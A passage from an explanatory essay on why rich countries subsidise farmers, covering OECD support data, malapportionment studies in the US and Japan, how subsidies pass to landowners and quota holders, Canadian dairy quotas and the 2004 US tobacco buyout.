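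The worldwide total is a poor guide to the influence of farmers in rich countries, because China now provides much of the support. In 2000–02, the European Union, Japan and the United States provided 64 percent of all positive support to producers in the covered countries, and China provided 7 percent. By 2022–24, the three provided 26 percent and China 44 percent. China's price support roughly doubled in 2012.

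### Few farmers, very different support

The next table gives net support to producers (%PSE). OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2025* (2025) puts it between 40 and 49 percent in Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and South Korea, and between −11 and −15 percent in Argentina, Viet Nam and India.

| Country | Net support to producers, % of gross farm receipts | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
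| Switzerland | 48 (2021–23) | Farm prices 43% above world prices, plus direct payments |
| Norway | 47 (2022–24) | One of the four highest levels |
| Japan | 32 (2022–24) | Mainly border measures such as tariffs |
| European Union | 16.4 (2022–24) | Many direct payments that don't depend on output |
| United States | 7.0 (2022–24) | About half the OECD average |
| New Zealand | Close to zero (late 2000s) | Government abolished nearly all support |
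| China | Positive (2022–24) | 44% of all positive support to producers in 54 countries |
| India | Between −11 and −15 (2022–24) | Policy holds many farm prices below world prices |

The table's data come from the OECD for Switzerland, *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted* for the next four rows, Anderson and colleagues for New Zealand, and the OECD for China.

India's entry differs from its RRA of zero in the 2000s because the RRA compares farms with factories, while the %PSE compares domestic with world prices. India also taxes its farmers through low prices while subsidising their inputs. In the early 2000s these subsidies added 10 percentage points to its NRA.

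Farmers are a small minority of workers in all six rich economies, yet support ranges from almost nothing to nearly half of farm receipts. A shrinking farm population may make generous support possible, but other factors determine how much farmers get. The countries that give the most support have mountains, short growing seasons or little farmland per person, while New Zealand and the United States can grow many foods more cheaply than most competitors.

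### What income and land account for

Anderson and colleagues report a regression that predicts a country's RRA in a given year from the logarithms of its income per head and arable land per head. It includes a squared income term, which allows the relationship between income and the RRA to curve. Land per head is a proxy for comparative advantage, meaning how cheaply a country can produce food compared with other goods. Across 2,336 yearly observations from 1955 to 2007, the regression accounts for 59 percent of the variation in the RRA. The share is 72 percent within Asia, 42 percent among rich countries, 33 percent in Latin America and 7 percent in Africa.

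The size of the coefficients implies that the RRA enters the formula as a fraction, so that 0.5 means 50 percent. If so, a country with an income of 2,000 dollars a head has a predicted RRA about 14 percentage points higher than one with 1,000 dollars and the same arable land per head. Between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars, the difference is about 34 points. Doubling the arable land per head lowers the predicted RRA by about 16 points worldwide and about 21 points among rich countries.

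Much of the 59 percent of variation that the formula explains worldwide comes from the contrast between very poor and very rich countries, which is the development paradox itself. Among rich countries, the formula leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. In Africa it explains almost none, so income and land do not account for why some African governments taxed their farmers more heavily than others.

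The observations aren't independent either. Japan's policy in 1981 was much the same as in 1980, so the second year adds little evidence. The effective sample size is closer to the number of countries than to 2,336, so the estimates are less certain than the reported standard errors suggest.

The bigger problem is that the formula doesn't include the number of farmers. Income stands in for it, and for everything else that changes as countries get rich. Adding the farm share as a third predictor would not help much, because separating its effect from that of income requires rich countries with many farmers or poor countries with few, and there are hardly any.

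An older study, *The Structure of Agricultural Protection in Industrial Countries* (1986) by the economists Masayoshi Honma and Yujiro Hayami, did include farming's share of the economy. It compared industrial countries between 1955 and 1980 and found more protection where farming had lost comparative advantage and where it had become a smaller part of the economy. This result bears more directly on the question, and the countries are more alike than Norway and Ethiopia. But they were also growing richer throughout those years, so the apparent effect of the farm share could still be an effect of income.

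Comparisons between products avoid that difficulty, since every product in a country shares the same national income and farm population. Anderson and colleagues find that sugar, rice and milk get high assistance in almost every country. Feed grains and soybeans, which livestock farmers buy, get little anywhere. Rich countries support cotton, while poor ones tax it heavily. In Japan, a product's NRA typically differed from the national average by 55 points in the 1960s, 159 in the 1980s and 124 in the 2000s. These differences are hard to explain if farmers are treated as one group with one level of influence. They fit Olson's theory somewhat better, because growers organise by product, but they also fit the simpler rule that governments protect whatever their own farmers can't grow at the world price.

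### Longer histories and changes of government

The economic historian Peter Lindert traced farm policy back to before the Second World War in *Historical Patterns of Agricultural Policy* (1991). He found that country after country shifted from taxing farmers to subsidising them as it industrialised, and that governments tend to tax export crops and protect those that compete with imports. The World Bank data show the same bias against trade, although it has weakened in developing countries as most of them phased out export taxes.

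This second pattern suggests that governments' need for revenue explains part of the paradox. A poor government that can't collect income tax can still tax trade at the port. While the country exports food, an export tax raises revenue and lowers what farmers earn. Once industrial growth has turned the country into a food importer, an import tariff raises revenue and increases what farmers earn. Farmers' treatment would then improve even if they had gained no political influence. This explanation is weaker for rich countries, where tariffs are a minor source of revenue, so it better explains how protection began than why it lasted.

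Johan Swinnen, Anurag Banerjee and Harry de Gorter studied Belgium statistically over about a century, starting in the late nineteenth century, in *Economic Development, Institutional Change, and the Political Economy of Agricultural Protection* (2001). They tested whether changes in electoral rules affected agricultural protection, after accounting for changes in the economy. They found that economic change and some electoral reforms both affected it. Protection rose when many small farmers and tenants gained the vote. Other extensions of the vote had no such effect because they brought in opponents of high food prices as well as supporters.

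The Belgian result is more precise than any comparison of rich and poor countries because it links farm protection to who gained the vote. But Belgium had only a handful of voting reforms, and some happened around the time of wars and slumps that also affected farm policy. Belgium also began to share a farm policy with its neighbours in the 1960s, so it no longer made later decisions alone.

*Political Reforms and Public Policy* (2014), by Alessandro Olper, Jan Fałkowski and Swinnen, covers 74 countries between 1955 and 2005. It compares changes in farm assistance in countries that switched between dictatorship and democracy with changes in countries that did not. Democratisation led governments to tax farmers less, subsidise them more, or both. The switches happened mostly in countries where farmers were a majority, so parties there had to please them to win elections.

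In poor countries, large numbers appear to help farmers if they can vote. The development paradox may arise partly because poor countries with many farmers were also more often dictatorships, which could ignore them. Large numbers can't explain why farmers in old democracies did well even after they had shrunk to 2 or 3 percent of the electorate.

The party in office may matter too. Olper, in *Land Inequality, Government Ideology and Agricultural Protection* (2007), found that right-wing governments on average protected farmers more than left-wing ones did, except that left-wing governments tended to protect them more in unequal societies. It is hard to say how much of this is due to ideology, because farmers in many countries vote for right-wing parties, and a conservative government that raises milk prices may simply be rewarding its own voters.

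Countries don't become democracies at random either. Prosperity, urban growth and pressure from abroad can change both the regime and farm policy, and comparing countries that became democracies with those that didn't removes only the influences that both groups shared. South Korea is the obvious exception to the idea that farm support follows democracy. Its RRA turned positive in the early 1970s under the dictator Park Chung-hee, and the country did not hold a free presidential election until the end of 1987. By then its farmers were already among the most protected in the world.

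## Rural votes that count for more

In many democracies, a rural vote counts for more than an urban one. If a rural district has half as many people as an urban one and each elects one member, a rural voter has twice the say. This is malapportionment, which Wodak (2025) defines in *Malapportionment* as electoral districts with different ratios of people to representation. Malapportionment could explain how farmers kept their influence, because seats can stay in the countryside after the people have left.

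### Measuring unequal districts

The simplest measure of unequal representation compares the number of people per seat. If a city of 150,000 people and a rural district of 50,000 each have one seat, the ratio is 3 to 1. Courts and newspapers often use this ratio, but in a country with more districts it compares only the two extremes and ignores the rest.

Samuels and Snyder (2001), in *The Value of a Vote*, calculated malapportionment for 78 countries with an index that covers the whole chamber:

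MAL = ½ × Σ |share of seats − share of population|

The sum runs over all districts. In the example, the city has 75 percent of the people and 50 percent of the seats, and the rural district has 25 percent of the people and 50 percent of the seats. The two shares differ by 25 points in each district, so the index is half of 50 points, or 0.25. This means a quarter of the chamber's seats would have to move from the rural district to the city to match the population. The index is zero if every district has the same number of people per seat.

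The index doesn't show who benefits. If the 50,000 people lived in a city centre and the 150,000 in the countryside, the index would still be 0.25, but farmers would be at a disadvantage.

The US Senate gives every state two seats. At the 2020 census California had about 39.5 million people and Wyoming fewer than 600,000, a ratio of about 68 to 1. The 17 states with above-average populations held 70 percent of the people in the fifty states but only 34 percent of the seats, so 36 percent of seats would have to move to other states for representation to match population. The average for upper houses around the world is about 26 percent. In recent elections to Japan's upper house, the prefectural district with the most voters per seat had about three times as many as the one with the fewest. Japanese law now aims to keep this ratio below 2 to 1 in the lower house, though small population shifts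 have since pushed it above that limit.

The Senate gives small states more senators per person, but not all small states are farm states. It favours the Dakotas, Nebraska and Montana, where farming matters a good deal, but also Rhode Island and Alaska, which have little farming. California produces more farm output than any other state and has the fewest senators per person, so its farmers have less representation in the Senate than people in Rhode Island who don't farm.

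Samuels and Snyder also found that African and especially Latin American countries tend to have highly malapportioned systems. This makes it harder to explain the development paradox by rural overrepresentation, because many governments in those regions taxed their farmers for decades. Extra rural seats may have helped landowners or ruling parties that controlled the rural vote, without helping most of the people who farmed there.

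### What a seat was worth in American states

Countries with unequal districts differ from others in many ways, so the better evidence comes from places where the rules changed. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) and later cases, the US Supreme Court required states to draw legislative districts with equal populations. Before these rulings, only New Hampshire and Wisconsin came close to doing so in both chambers, and California's state senate followed the principle of one county, one vote. Within about ten years, every state had redrawn its districts.

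Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder treated the rulings as a natural experiment in *Equal Votes, Equal Money*, a 2000 working paper that the *American Political Science Review* published in 2002. They measured each county's representation by dividing its seats per person by the seats per person in the whole state. In the example above, the rural district scores 2 and the city 0.67. In 1960 the average American county scored 1.65 in its state's lower house. About three quarters of counties were overrepresented, but they held only 29 percent of the population.

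The study covered 3,022 counties. It measured how much money per person state governments sent to local governments for things like schools, roads, health and welfare, relative to the rest of the state. It compared the average for 1957 and 1962 with the average for 1977 and 1982.

After allowing for changes in poverty, income and turnout, Ansolabehere and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.17 between the logarithms of representation and money per person. This means that doubling a county's seats per person raised its money per person by about 12.5 percent (2 to the power of 0.17 is about 1.125). They describe the increase as almost 20 percent, which overstates it. If legislators had split the money evenly between seats, the county's money per person would have doubled. The relationship was positive in 47 of the 48 states they examined.

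Comparing each county with itself over time removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as political power that won a county both the seats and the money. If the extra seats brought in the money, a county's representation in 1960 should also stop predicting how much it received once those seats were gone. The coefficient fell from 0.18 in the earlier period to 0.05 in the later one. Most of the remaining association came from the South, where rural politicians kept control of many legislatures into the 1970s.

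Ansolabehere and colleagues calculate that the redrawing moved about $7 billion a year to counties that had been short of seats. The most overrepresented 5 percent of counties lost about $268 per person a year. The researchers rounded the coefficient up from 0.17 to 0.2, and without rounding the total would be nearer $6 billion. That is less than a tenth of what the overrepresented counties received.

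This result surprised people because researchers had looked for effects of the rulings for years and found few, as Persily, Kousser and Egan describe in *The Complicated Impact of One Person, One Vote on Political Competition*. Most early studies tested whether states with fairer districts spent more overall. Cities and suburbs both gained seats, but suburban members tended to resist the spending that urban members wanted, so total spending hardly changed even as the money went to different places. *The Last Shall Be Last*, a study of six states, finds the same rural advantage in spending per constituent by legislative district.

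None of this money was farm support. State grants to local governments were only about 20 percent of state revenue, and a new school helps teachers and shopkeepers as much as farmers. The American study is strong evidence that seats bring money to places, but it can't show how much of that money went to farmers, or whether seats have the same effect on price supports, which Congress decides.

The evidence on federal spending is thinner. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, who concluded in 1988 that federal policy moved away from rural areas after the rulings. They also cite two studies of the Senate. A 1995 study found that representation had very large effects on federal money, while a 1998 study found small and statistically weak ones.

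### Japan's reform of 1994

Japan, which protects its farmers much more, is a second case. Rural areas had long held extra seats in its lower house, and a new electoral law in 1994 removed much of the imbalance. Horiuchi and Saito's *Reapportionment and Redistribution* (2003) compared subsidies to municipalities before and after the law. Municipalities in overrepresented districts received significantly more per person in both periods. Where a municipality's seats per person changed, its subsidies per person changed in the same direction, so more equal votes led to more equal transfers.

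Corruption scandals, including the Recruit shares scandal of 1988, led to the reform, according to JCIE's *Overview*. That helps the research design, because nobody passed the law to cut rural subsidies. But Japanese politicians wrote the new rules themselves, whereas a court forced new rules on American legislators, so Japan's reform is a slightly less clean experiment.

Here too the outcome was money for local governments, and those with an extra representative also borrowed and spent more, largely on public works. A rural seat in Japan could therefore bring roads and bridges to a district without raising the price of rice. Japan's farm support was still 32 percent of gross farm receipts in 2022–24, nearly thirty years after the reform. Support might have been higher if the extra seats had stayed, but this level makes it hard to believe that it depended mainly on them.

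### Farmers in marginal seats

Farmers could also gain from the electoral system when all districts have the same number of voters. Suppose a country has 100 districts of 1,000 voters each, and 2 percent of its voters farm. All 2,000 farmers live in 20 rural districts, where they make up a tenth of the voters. Under proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their national share of the vote, a party that wins all the farmers' votes from its rival gains about two seats.

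Suppose 20 rural districts each elect one member by simple majority, and each has 1,000 voters, 100 of them farmers. If all the farmers in a district switch parties, the lead there changes by 200 votes, or 20 percentage points. The party they switch to could gain up to 20 seats if the districts are close, and none if they are safe. Farmers' influence therefore depends on how close elections are where they live, which no measure of malapportionment captures.

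The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini developed a more general version of this idea. They predicted that majoritarian systems, with their small districts, would favour benefits for particular places, and that proportional systems would favour broad programmes such as welfare. Gordon Rausser and Gérard Roland applied such reasoning to farming in 2010. According to Anderson and colleagues, they predicted that rich countries would distort farm markets more under majoritarian elections, because a farmer is much more likely to have the median income in a rural district than in the whole country. Parties competing for the median voter would then court farmers in rural districts. They also predicted that rich countries with presidential governments would distort farm markets more than those with parliamentary ones.

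Current levels of farm support don't fit this theory well. Switzerland, Norway and Iceland, among the most generous countries, elect their lower houses by proportional representation. The United States has single-member districts and a president, and gives far less. New Zealand abolished nearly all its farm support after 1984, while it still elected its parliament from single-member districts. It moved to a mixed system only in the early 1990s (Sakamoto, *Explaining Electoral Reform*). A handful of countries can't refute a theory that holds everything else equal, but other differences between these countries easily outweigh any effect of electoral rules.

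Japan's reform even seems to have worked against the prediction. Before 1994 most districts elected several members, and a large party ran several candidates in the same district and had to divide its supporters between them. Rosenbluth, Saito and Yamada argue in *Electoral Adaptation in Japan* that this made parties rely on groups they could easily mobilise and monitor, including members of farm cooperatives. Under the new, largely majoritarian rules, appeals to the general public became a better way to win. If the researchers are right, Japanese farmers mattered because they were organised and could vote as instructed, which is closer to Olson's explanation than to one based on unequal districts.

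Thies and Porche (2007), in *The Political Economy of Agricultural Protection*, studied farm support using OECD figures for 1986 to 2001. Besides the usual economic factors, they examined political institutions, including federalism, the number of parties, the timing of elections and veto players (people or bodies who must agree to a change in policy). They concluded that support for farmers follows the same general patterns as protection for other industries.

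This weakens the idea that farming needs a special political theory, but it doesn't settle whether extra rural seats increase farm support, because they did not set out to test unequal districts. Their federalism variable may still pick up some of the effect. Samuels and Snyder found that federalism helps explain which upper houses are malapportioned, so a link between federalism and farm support could come from extra rural seats or from something else about federations.

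### From rural seats to farm subsidies

Rural overrepresentation doesn't by itself explain why rural seats produce farm subsidies, because most rural voters don't farm. About 14 percent of Americans live outside metropolitan areas, and less than 2 percent of jobs are on farms. Even if every farm job were in a rural county, only about one rural worker in seven would have one. The others might prefer spending on hospitals or roads to farm subsidies.

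A rural legislator may still put farmers first, because farm policy is one of the few national policies that matter far more in a rural district than elsewhere. Farmers vote based on it, banks and grain merchants depend on it, and other rural voters have no competing cause that unites them. This seems to me a plausible account of the Dakotas, but it only works if farmers are organised or unusually attentive. Malapportionment therefore magnifies influence that farmers must get from another source.

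Countries with fairly equal districts have also protected their farmers heavily. Finland allocates the seats in its single chamber by population, and it was among the most protective countries in Europe before it joined the European Union in 1995. South Korea's farm support began under a dictatorship and has stayed high, even though the constitutional court has since ruled that the largest district can have at most twice as many people as the smallest.

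American farmers kept their political power even though court rulings in the 1960s gave people at the time reason to expect they would lose it. The economist Marion Clawson set out the reasons for expecting a loss in his 1968 work *Policy Directions for US Agriculture*. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reprints an extract. Farming areas and their small towns had lost about a dozen seats in the House of Representatives in 1962, after the 1960 census, and Clawson expected another major loss in 1972 and probably one more in 1982.

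He thought the indirect losses might be worse. Rural members had been able to trade their votes for urban support, and he believed that the farm act of 1965 would not have passed in the same form without urban members. If liberal members from the cities became numerous enough, they could pass their own programmes without supporting farm programmes in return for rural votes. Candidates in mixed districts would stop courting farmers once doing so lost them more votes than it won. He wondered whether large parts of the farm programmes might suddenly be lost.

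Congress has kept passing farm laws for more than half a century, and urban members still vote for many of them in exchange for food aid. Anderson and colleagues cite research from 2010 that found American farm lobbies quite successful at advancing their interests at home, even under world trade rules. Clawson was probably right about which way seats would shift, but he overestimated how much the farm programmes depended on them.

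He had also seen why the programmes might survive. Officials and farm organisations had a stake in them, and he pointed out that a group too weak to win a new programme may still be strong enough to keep an old one. Because he wrote down this lock-in argument before anyone knew the outcome, it deserves more credit than an explanation fitted afterwards.

Malapportionment may still help explain why the programmes survived, because the rulings applied to the House and the state legislatures but not to the Senate. Any farm bill still needs a majority there, and Nebraska has as many votes as New York. Even though the programmes survived, American support might be more generous today if rural districts had kept their extra members. The county study could compare thousands of places that gained or lost seats at the same time, but no such comparison is possible for federal farm policy, because there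 is only one.

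## Who ends up with the money

Votes, seats and lobbies help explain why governments support farming, but farmers don't always keep the payments they receive. They may have to pass the money on to their landlords as higher rent, or to the companies that sell them fertiliser. If that happens often, some of what looks like farmers' political power belongs to landlords and suppliers.

### Why landowners gain

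Economists call the final division of a subsidy its incidence. Suppose an acre rents for 100 a year and the government starts paying 50 a year to whoever farms it. At the old rent the tenant is 50 better off, so a neighbour offers the landlord 120 for the lease, and another farmer offers 140. The bidding stops near 150, where the tenant earns no more from the acre than before the subsidy. The landlord gains the whole 50, even though the government sends the cheque to the tenant.

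A farm subsidy lets landlords charge more rent because nobody can make more land. If a subsidy pushes up the price of tractors, factories build more of them until the price comes back down. A subsidy therefore tends to end up with whoever owns whatever is hardest to increase, usually land but sometimes a licence to produce.

Only about 25 percent of support for inputs such as fertiliser becomes extra farm income, partly because suppliers who can't quickly make more fertiliser can charge more for it. Some of the rest is wasted, because cheap fertiliser leads farmers to use more than is worth its full cost. The OECD takes the 25 percent figure from economic models, not farm accounts, so the exact share is uncertain.

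An owner who farms his own acre also gains, and he can turn the gain into cash by selling. If buyers expect 50 a year for ever and could earn 5 percent on their money elsewhere, they will pay 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 more for the acre. This building of expected subsidies into the price of land is called capitalisation.

Buyers who fear repeal pay less. Suppose that after each yearly payment there is a 10 percent chance that the government abolishes the scheme for good. The subsidy's value *V* is then next year's payment plus a 90 percent chance of still holding something worth *V*, discounted by a year's interest:

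V = (50 + 0.9 × V) / 1.05

This gives V = 50 / 0.15, or about 333. A 10 percent yearly risk of repeal removes two thirds of what the subsidy adds to the price of land.

### The transitional gains trap

The economist Gordon Tullock noticed that many government programmes seem to do little for the industries they are supposed to help. In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), he argued that the people in the industry when a programme begins receive the gain, and that their successors pay for it in advance. His main example was taxi medallions, the licences that some cities require for each cab (AdamSmithWorks, *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock*, 2023).

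In the example above, the acre that rents for 100 is worth 2,000 at 5 percent interest. Once it brings in 150, it is worth 3,000, so whoever owns it when the subsidy begins gains 1,000. A later buyer pays 3,000 and earns 150 a year, the same 5 percent he could earn elsewhere, so he gains nothing from the subsidy. If he borrowed 2,000 of the price and the government then ends the subsidy, the acre is worth only what he owes on it, and he loses the entire 1,000 he put in.

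*The Buck Stops Where?*, a study of a large sample of American farmland values, concludes that new owners pay for the expected benefits of the subsidy when they buy land, so the gains stay with former owners. This makes repeal hard to defend in public, because the farmers who would lose did not get rich from the subsidy, and those who did may have left farming long ago.

A reader commenting on Econlib (2018) objected that an owner who has held the land since before the subsidy began would also lose 1,000 from repeal. The later buyer therefore has no financial reason to fight harder than that owner. Tullock's argument explains why repeal seems unfair, and why it bankrupts people with large debts, better than it explains why farmers lobby.

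Who ends up with the money also depends on whether buyers correctly guess how long a subsidy will last. A buyer who paid 333 for a subsidy that he thought might soon end makes far more than a normal return if it lasts for thirty years. In 1996 the US Congress set a seven-year schedule for phasing out farmers' main subsidies, but it raised the 1998 payments by half after crop prices fell, doubled payments with further laws in 1999 and 2000, and increased subsidies again in 2002. Anyone who bought land in 1996 at a price that assumed the phase-out therefore received payments that the price had not included.

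If a subsidy wastes money, taxpayers could in principle compensate every owner for its repeal and still come out ahead. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that the trap persists because governments struggle to promise compensation believably. A farmer who gives up a subsidy in return for ten annual payments has to trust legislators who haven't been elected yet. After the American experience of 1996, taxpayers worry that they may pay for a repeal that the next legislature undoes.

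Long notice reduces the loss. If the government announces that the payment of 50 will end after twenty years, the remaining payments are still worth about 623 today, so the price of the acre falls by about 377 instead of 1,000. But the government can easily break a promise to end payments in twenty years.

### Quotas in Canada

A production quota is a licence to sell a fixed amount, and it keeps prices up by limiting supply. Canada has used quotas for milk since the 1970s, and many farmers got theirs free. In early 2025, the quota for a kilogram of butterfat a day, roughly what one cow produces, cost C$24,000, according to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada (2025). According to a press report on the trade site Dairynews7x7, that was the price in Quebec, which caps it, and the average in Alberta, where there is no cap, was C$53,990.

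At the capped price, someone starting a dairy farm with 100 cows needs about C$2.4 million of quota before buying any cows. Borrowing that much at 5 percent costs C$120,000 a year in interest. Part of the high milk price that shoppers pay therefore goes to the new farmer's bank and to the farmer who sold the quota. Banks accept quota as collateral, so they would also lose from a sudden repeal.

Canadian farmers held about C$22 billion of quota at the end of 2002, or 9.8 percent of all farm assets, according to Government of Canada figures. By 2024 it was worth C$50 billion. Both figures are uncertain, because very little quota is sold each year and farmers could not sell all of it at the same price. When demand for milk grows, the authorities give existing farmers extra quota for free. A critical article in Canadian Grocer estimates that recent increases added C$120,000 to C$135,000 to the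 value of a typical farm's quota. So not all Canadian dairy farmers are limited to a normal return.

Quota prices also show how safe farmers think the system is. If quota that would rent for 50 a year sells for only 300 when the interest rate is 5 percent, buyers must expect about a 10 percent chance each year of losing it. (This assumes the first year's income is also at risk. If it were certain, the price would be 333.) Barichello's *Policy Risk with ITQs* reports that three decades of such calculations for Canadian dairy show high but widely varying levels of perceived risk. The system's survival suggests that farmers may have greatly overestimated the risk of repeal.

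Estimates of the cost of buying back dairy quotas differ widely. Offsetting Behaviour (2010), an economist's blog, cites a study by the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, that put the quotas' market value at C$21 billion. The Conference Board of Canada, a research organisation, later estimated a cost of C$3.6 billion to C$4.7 billion, according to Global AgInvesting's *Cost of Ending Dairy Quotas Much Smaller than Expected*. The Conference Board used book value, the amount still recorded in farmers' accounts, because many farmers had paid nothing for their quota or had written off the cost. With 12,500 dairy farms at the time, its estimate works out to about C$290,000 to C$380,000 a farm, compared with more than C$1.6 million at market value.

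Paying farmers the book value of their quota follows Tullock's reasoning closely, since it compensates those who bought their quota and gives little to those who got it free. But the farmers who got it free would lose the most, so they have strong reason to oppose the plan. van Kooten (2019) blames the system's survival on lobbying by farmers and acquiescence by politicians. In June 2025 Canada went further and passed Bill C-202, which instructs the foreign minister to stop giving trading partners more access to its dairy, poultry and egg markets. RBC's *Supply Management Explained* (2025) notes that the associations of supply-managed farmers, who run 14,699 farms, strongly support the bill.

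### How American tobacco got out

In 2004 the United States ended a quota system that had limited tobacco production and supported prices since 1938. The high price led cigarette makers to buy cheaper foreign leaf, and each fall in demand led to smaller quotas. *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* (Capehart 2005) describes growers as caught in a downward spiral.

The law paid quota owners $7 for each pound of quota they had held in 2002, and growers $3 for each pound they were allowed to market. The total was about $9.6 billion over ten years, of which owners received $6.7 billion and growers $2.9 billion. Womach (2005), in *Tobacco Quota Buyout*, counts about 416,000 quota owners, of whom only some 57,000 still grew tobacco. The other 359,000, or 86 percent, were landlords who no longer did the work the programme was meant to support. Quota belonged to particular farms, and as small growers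 gave up, many of them or their heirs kept the quota and leased it to neighbours.

Several things made this repeal possible. Quotas had shrunk, so owners had less to lose by giving them up. Manufacturers and importers paid for the buyout, at about five cents a pack, so the money didn't come out of the federal budget. The Congressional Research Service (2004) had already pointed out this feature in earlier buyout bills. Owners also received contracts that they could sell to a bank for a lump sum, which partly solves Munger's problem, because a farmer who has already been paid doesn't need to trust Congress.

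Anti-smoking groups and the cigarette company Philip Morris also joined the farmers' campaign for a buyout, because they wanted the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco. Congress passed the buyout without the regulation. Manufacturers as a whole no longer had to make about $2.6 billion in payments they had promised to tobacco states, and they could expect leaf prices to fall by 20 to 30 percent, or by 30 to 40 percent on Capehart's figures. Few other farm programmes have a processing industry that would both pay for repeal and profit from it.

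### Measuring the landlord's share

Kirwan (2009) found in *The Incidence of U.S. Agricultural Subsidies on Farmland Rental Rates* that American landlords got about 25 cents of each extra subsidy dollar and tenants kept about 75, although in theory the landlord takes all of a per-acre payment.

Good land earns both higher rents and higher subsidies, so a simple comparison of farms would overstate how much subsidies raise rents. Kirwan therefore followed about 60,000 farms that rented land for cash in both 1992 and 1997, and compared the change in each farm's rent with the change in its subsidy. The 1996 law had raised the average subsidy rate on corn from 30 cents to 49 cents and left wheat nearly unchanged, so farms' gains or losses depended on what they had grown in the past, not on anything they did afterwards.

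The simple comparison suggested that landlords got 66 cents of each subsidy dollar. Adjusting for differences between farms that the census records, such as size and crops, lowered the figure to 44 cents, and comparing each farm with itself over time lowered it to 13 cents. But landlords and tenants had to agree 1992 rents in the spring, before they knew the autumn's subsidy, which makes the link between rents and subsidies look too weak. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 21 cents. Kirwan also estimated tenants' profits separately and found that they rose by about 70 cents per subsidy dollar on rented land. The two estimates add up to nearly a dollar, which makes a large error in either less likely.

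Tenants may keep so much because there are few of them. A landlord whose land has no good use except farming needs a tenant, and if only two or three large farms nearby want more land, they don't have to bid the rent up. Kirwan found that the landlord's share was higher where more tenants competed, and would approach 30 to 45 cents with no concentration. Landlords and tenants often deal with each other for years, so some may think it fair to share.

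Other estimates are much higher or lower, depending on the method and the timing of the data. A 1974 simulation put the landlords' share at 92 cents. Hendricks, Janzen and Dhuyvetter point out that many leases fix the rent for several years, so a study using data from too soon after a change will miss part of the landlord's gain. Kirwan's own estimates from 2005 data, three years after the 2002 law, ranged from 14 to 38 cents depending on the method, so he found no clear sign that the share grows with time. But his sample had fewer than 3,000 farms, so the test could easily have missed a moderate increase.

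A farm's average rent also mixes fields that receive subsidies with fields that don't. Kirwan and Roberts, in *Who Really Benefits from Agricultural Subsidies?*, matched subsidies to individual fields. They estimated from the field-level data that landlords got 10 to 25 cents of each subsidy dollar, while farm-level methods put the share at 20 to 79 cents on the same farms. Landlords got less from bigger tenants and from tenants who had rented for longer. An earlier paper on soybean and rice fields, *Who benefits from agricultural subsidies*, concludes that land prices do not fully reflect subsidies.

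If landlords get only a quarter of a permanent payment of 50, the payment adds 250 rather than 1,000 to what an investor would pay for the acre, and the trap is much weaker. But land prices may reflect more of the subsidy than rents do. Owners farm more than half of American farmland, and a farmer who plans to work the land himself will keep the whole payment, so he can bid more than an investor. *The Buck Stops Where?* finds a strong effect of subsidies on land values, which could be consistent with Kirwan's finding about rents.

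American estimates don't carry over directly to Europe. In much of the European Union, farmers have needed both a hectare of land and a payment entitlement to claim their main payment. If there are 100 entitlements for 120 hectares, entitlements are scarce and landlords can't capture much of the payment through rent, but if there are 120 entitlements for 100 hectares, land is scarce and they can. The same payment can therefore benefit different people in neighbouring countries.

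### Large farms and payment limits

Payments per acre or per hectare go mostly to those with the most land. The American formula in Kirwan's study multiplied a farm's registered acres by its past yield and a national rate, so a farm with ten times the acres and the same yield got ten times the money. The European Commission has long reported that about 80 percent of direct payments go to about 20 percent of recipients, which means the average recipient in the top fifth gets about sixteen times as much as the average recipient in the rest. Many of the rest have tiny holdings and earn most of their living elsewhere, so the gap reflects unequal landholding as much as any favour to large farms.

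The United States has limited payments per person since 1970, and the European Union has fought over similar caps. In 2025 Congress raised the main American limit from $125,000 to $155,000 a year. Because the limit applies to each person rather than each farm, a general partnership with four members who count as active in farming can receive up to $620,000. Large farms can avoid much of the effect by bringing in relatives as partners. Subsidised crop insurance has no such limit. Limits probably do more to reassure the public than to redistribute money, though they do cap what a single owner can collect.

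### Whose power is it?

Processors and suppliers, the farm lobby's well-financed allies, may themselves be winning some of the protection that farming gets. In a 1994 model by the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, industries offer politicians contributions in return for protection, and politicians weigh the money against the harm to everyone else. In the model, organised industries win more protection, especially where domestic production is large compared with imports. Anderson and colleagues count extensions of this model among the recent advances in explaining farm policy.

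Researchers can't easily use data on campaign contributions to separate farmers' influence from food companies'. A tariff on cheese helps both dairy farmers and cheese makers, so both may give to the same legislators. Companies also give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes contributions look more effective than they are.

In Canada, 519 dairy plants shipped C$19.76 billion of products in 2025, while 9,048 farms took in C$9.15 billion, according to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Overview of Canada's Dairy Industry* (2026). Processors, like farmers, gain from barriers against foreign cheese, but they also have to pay the high price of Canadian milk. American sweet makers have campaigned for decades against the sugar programme because it makes their main ingredient more expensive. If food companies ran farm policy, it would probably keep raw materials cheap.

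There is a stronger case that the money ends up with landowners. The best evidence is tobacco, where most of the people Congress compensated were landlords. Non-farmers own 94 percent of rented farmland in the United States. But on Kirwan's figures landlords get a small part of the payments, and by law the cheque goes to the farmer. Many landlords are also retired farmers or farmers' heirs, so the difference between landlords and farmers is partly one of age. In Canada the quota holders are working farmers, who would lose more from repeal than anyone else.

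A landlord can also gain from a subsidy that his tenant's organisation won, without joining anything or knowing how the programme works. Landlords matter politically mainly when somebody proposes repealing a subsidy, because hundreds of thousands of people who don't farm then realise they could lose money.

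## What the public thinks of farmers

Most people own no farmland and receive no farm payments, yet many tell pollsters they approve of farm support. The arguments from small losses and rational ignorance require only that voters don't object. If voters want to help farmers, politicians can support farmers much more easily, and people's beliefs about farming are part of the explanation.

### Farming as a better way of life

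Agrarianism is the belief that farming is morally better than other work, and that a country needs farmers for more than their food. Thomas Jefferson gave the best-known American version in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), where he called "those who labour in the earth" the chosen people of God. His argument was mainly political. He thought a man who works his own land depends on no employer and few customers, so nobody can tell him how to vote. Jefferson's own land did not fit this ideal, because slaves worked it.

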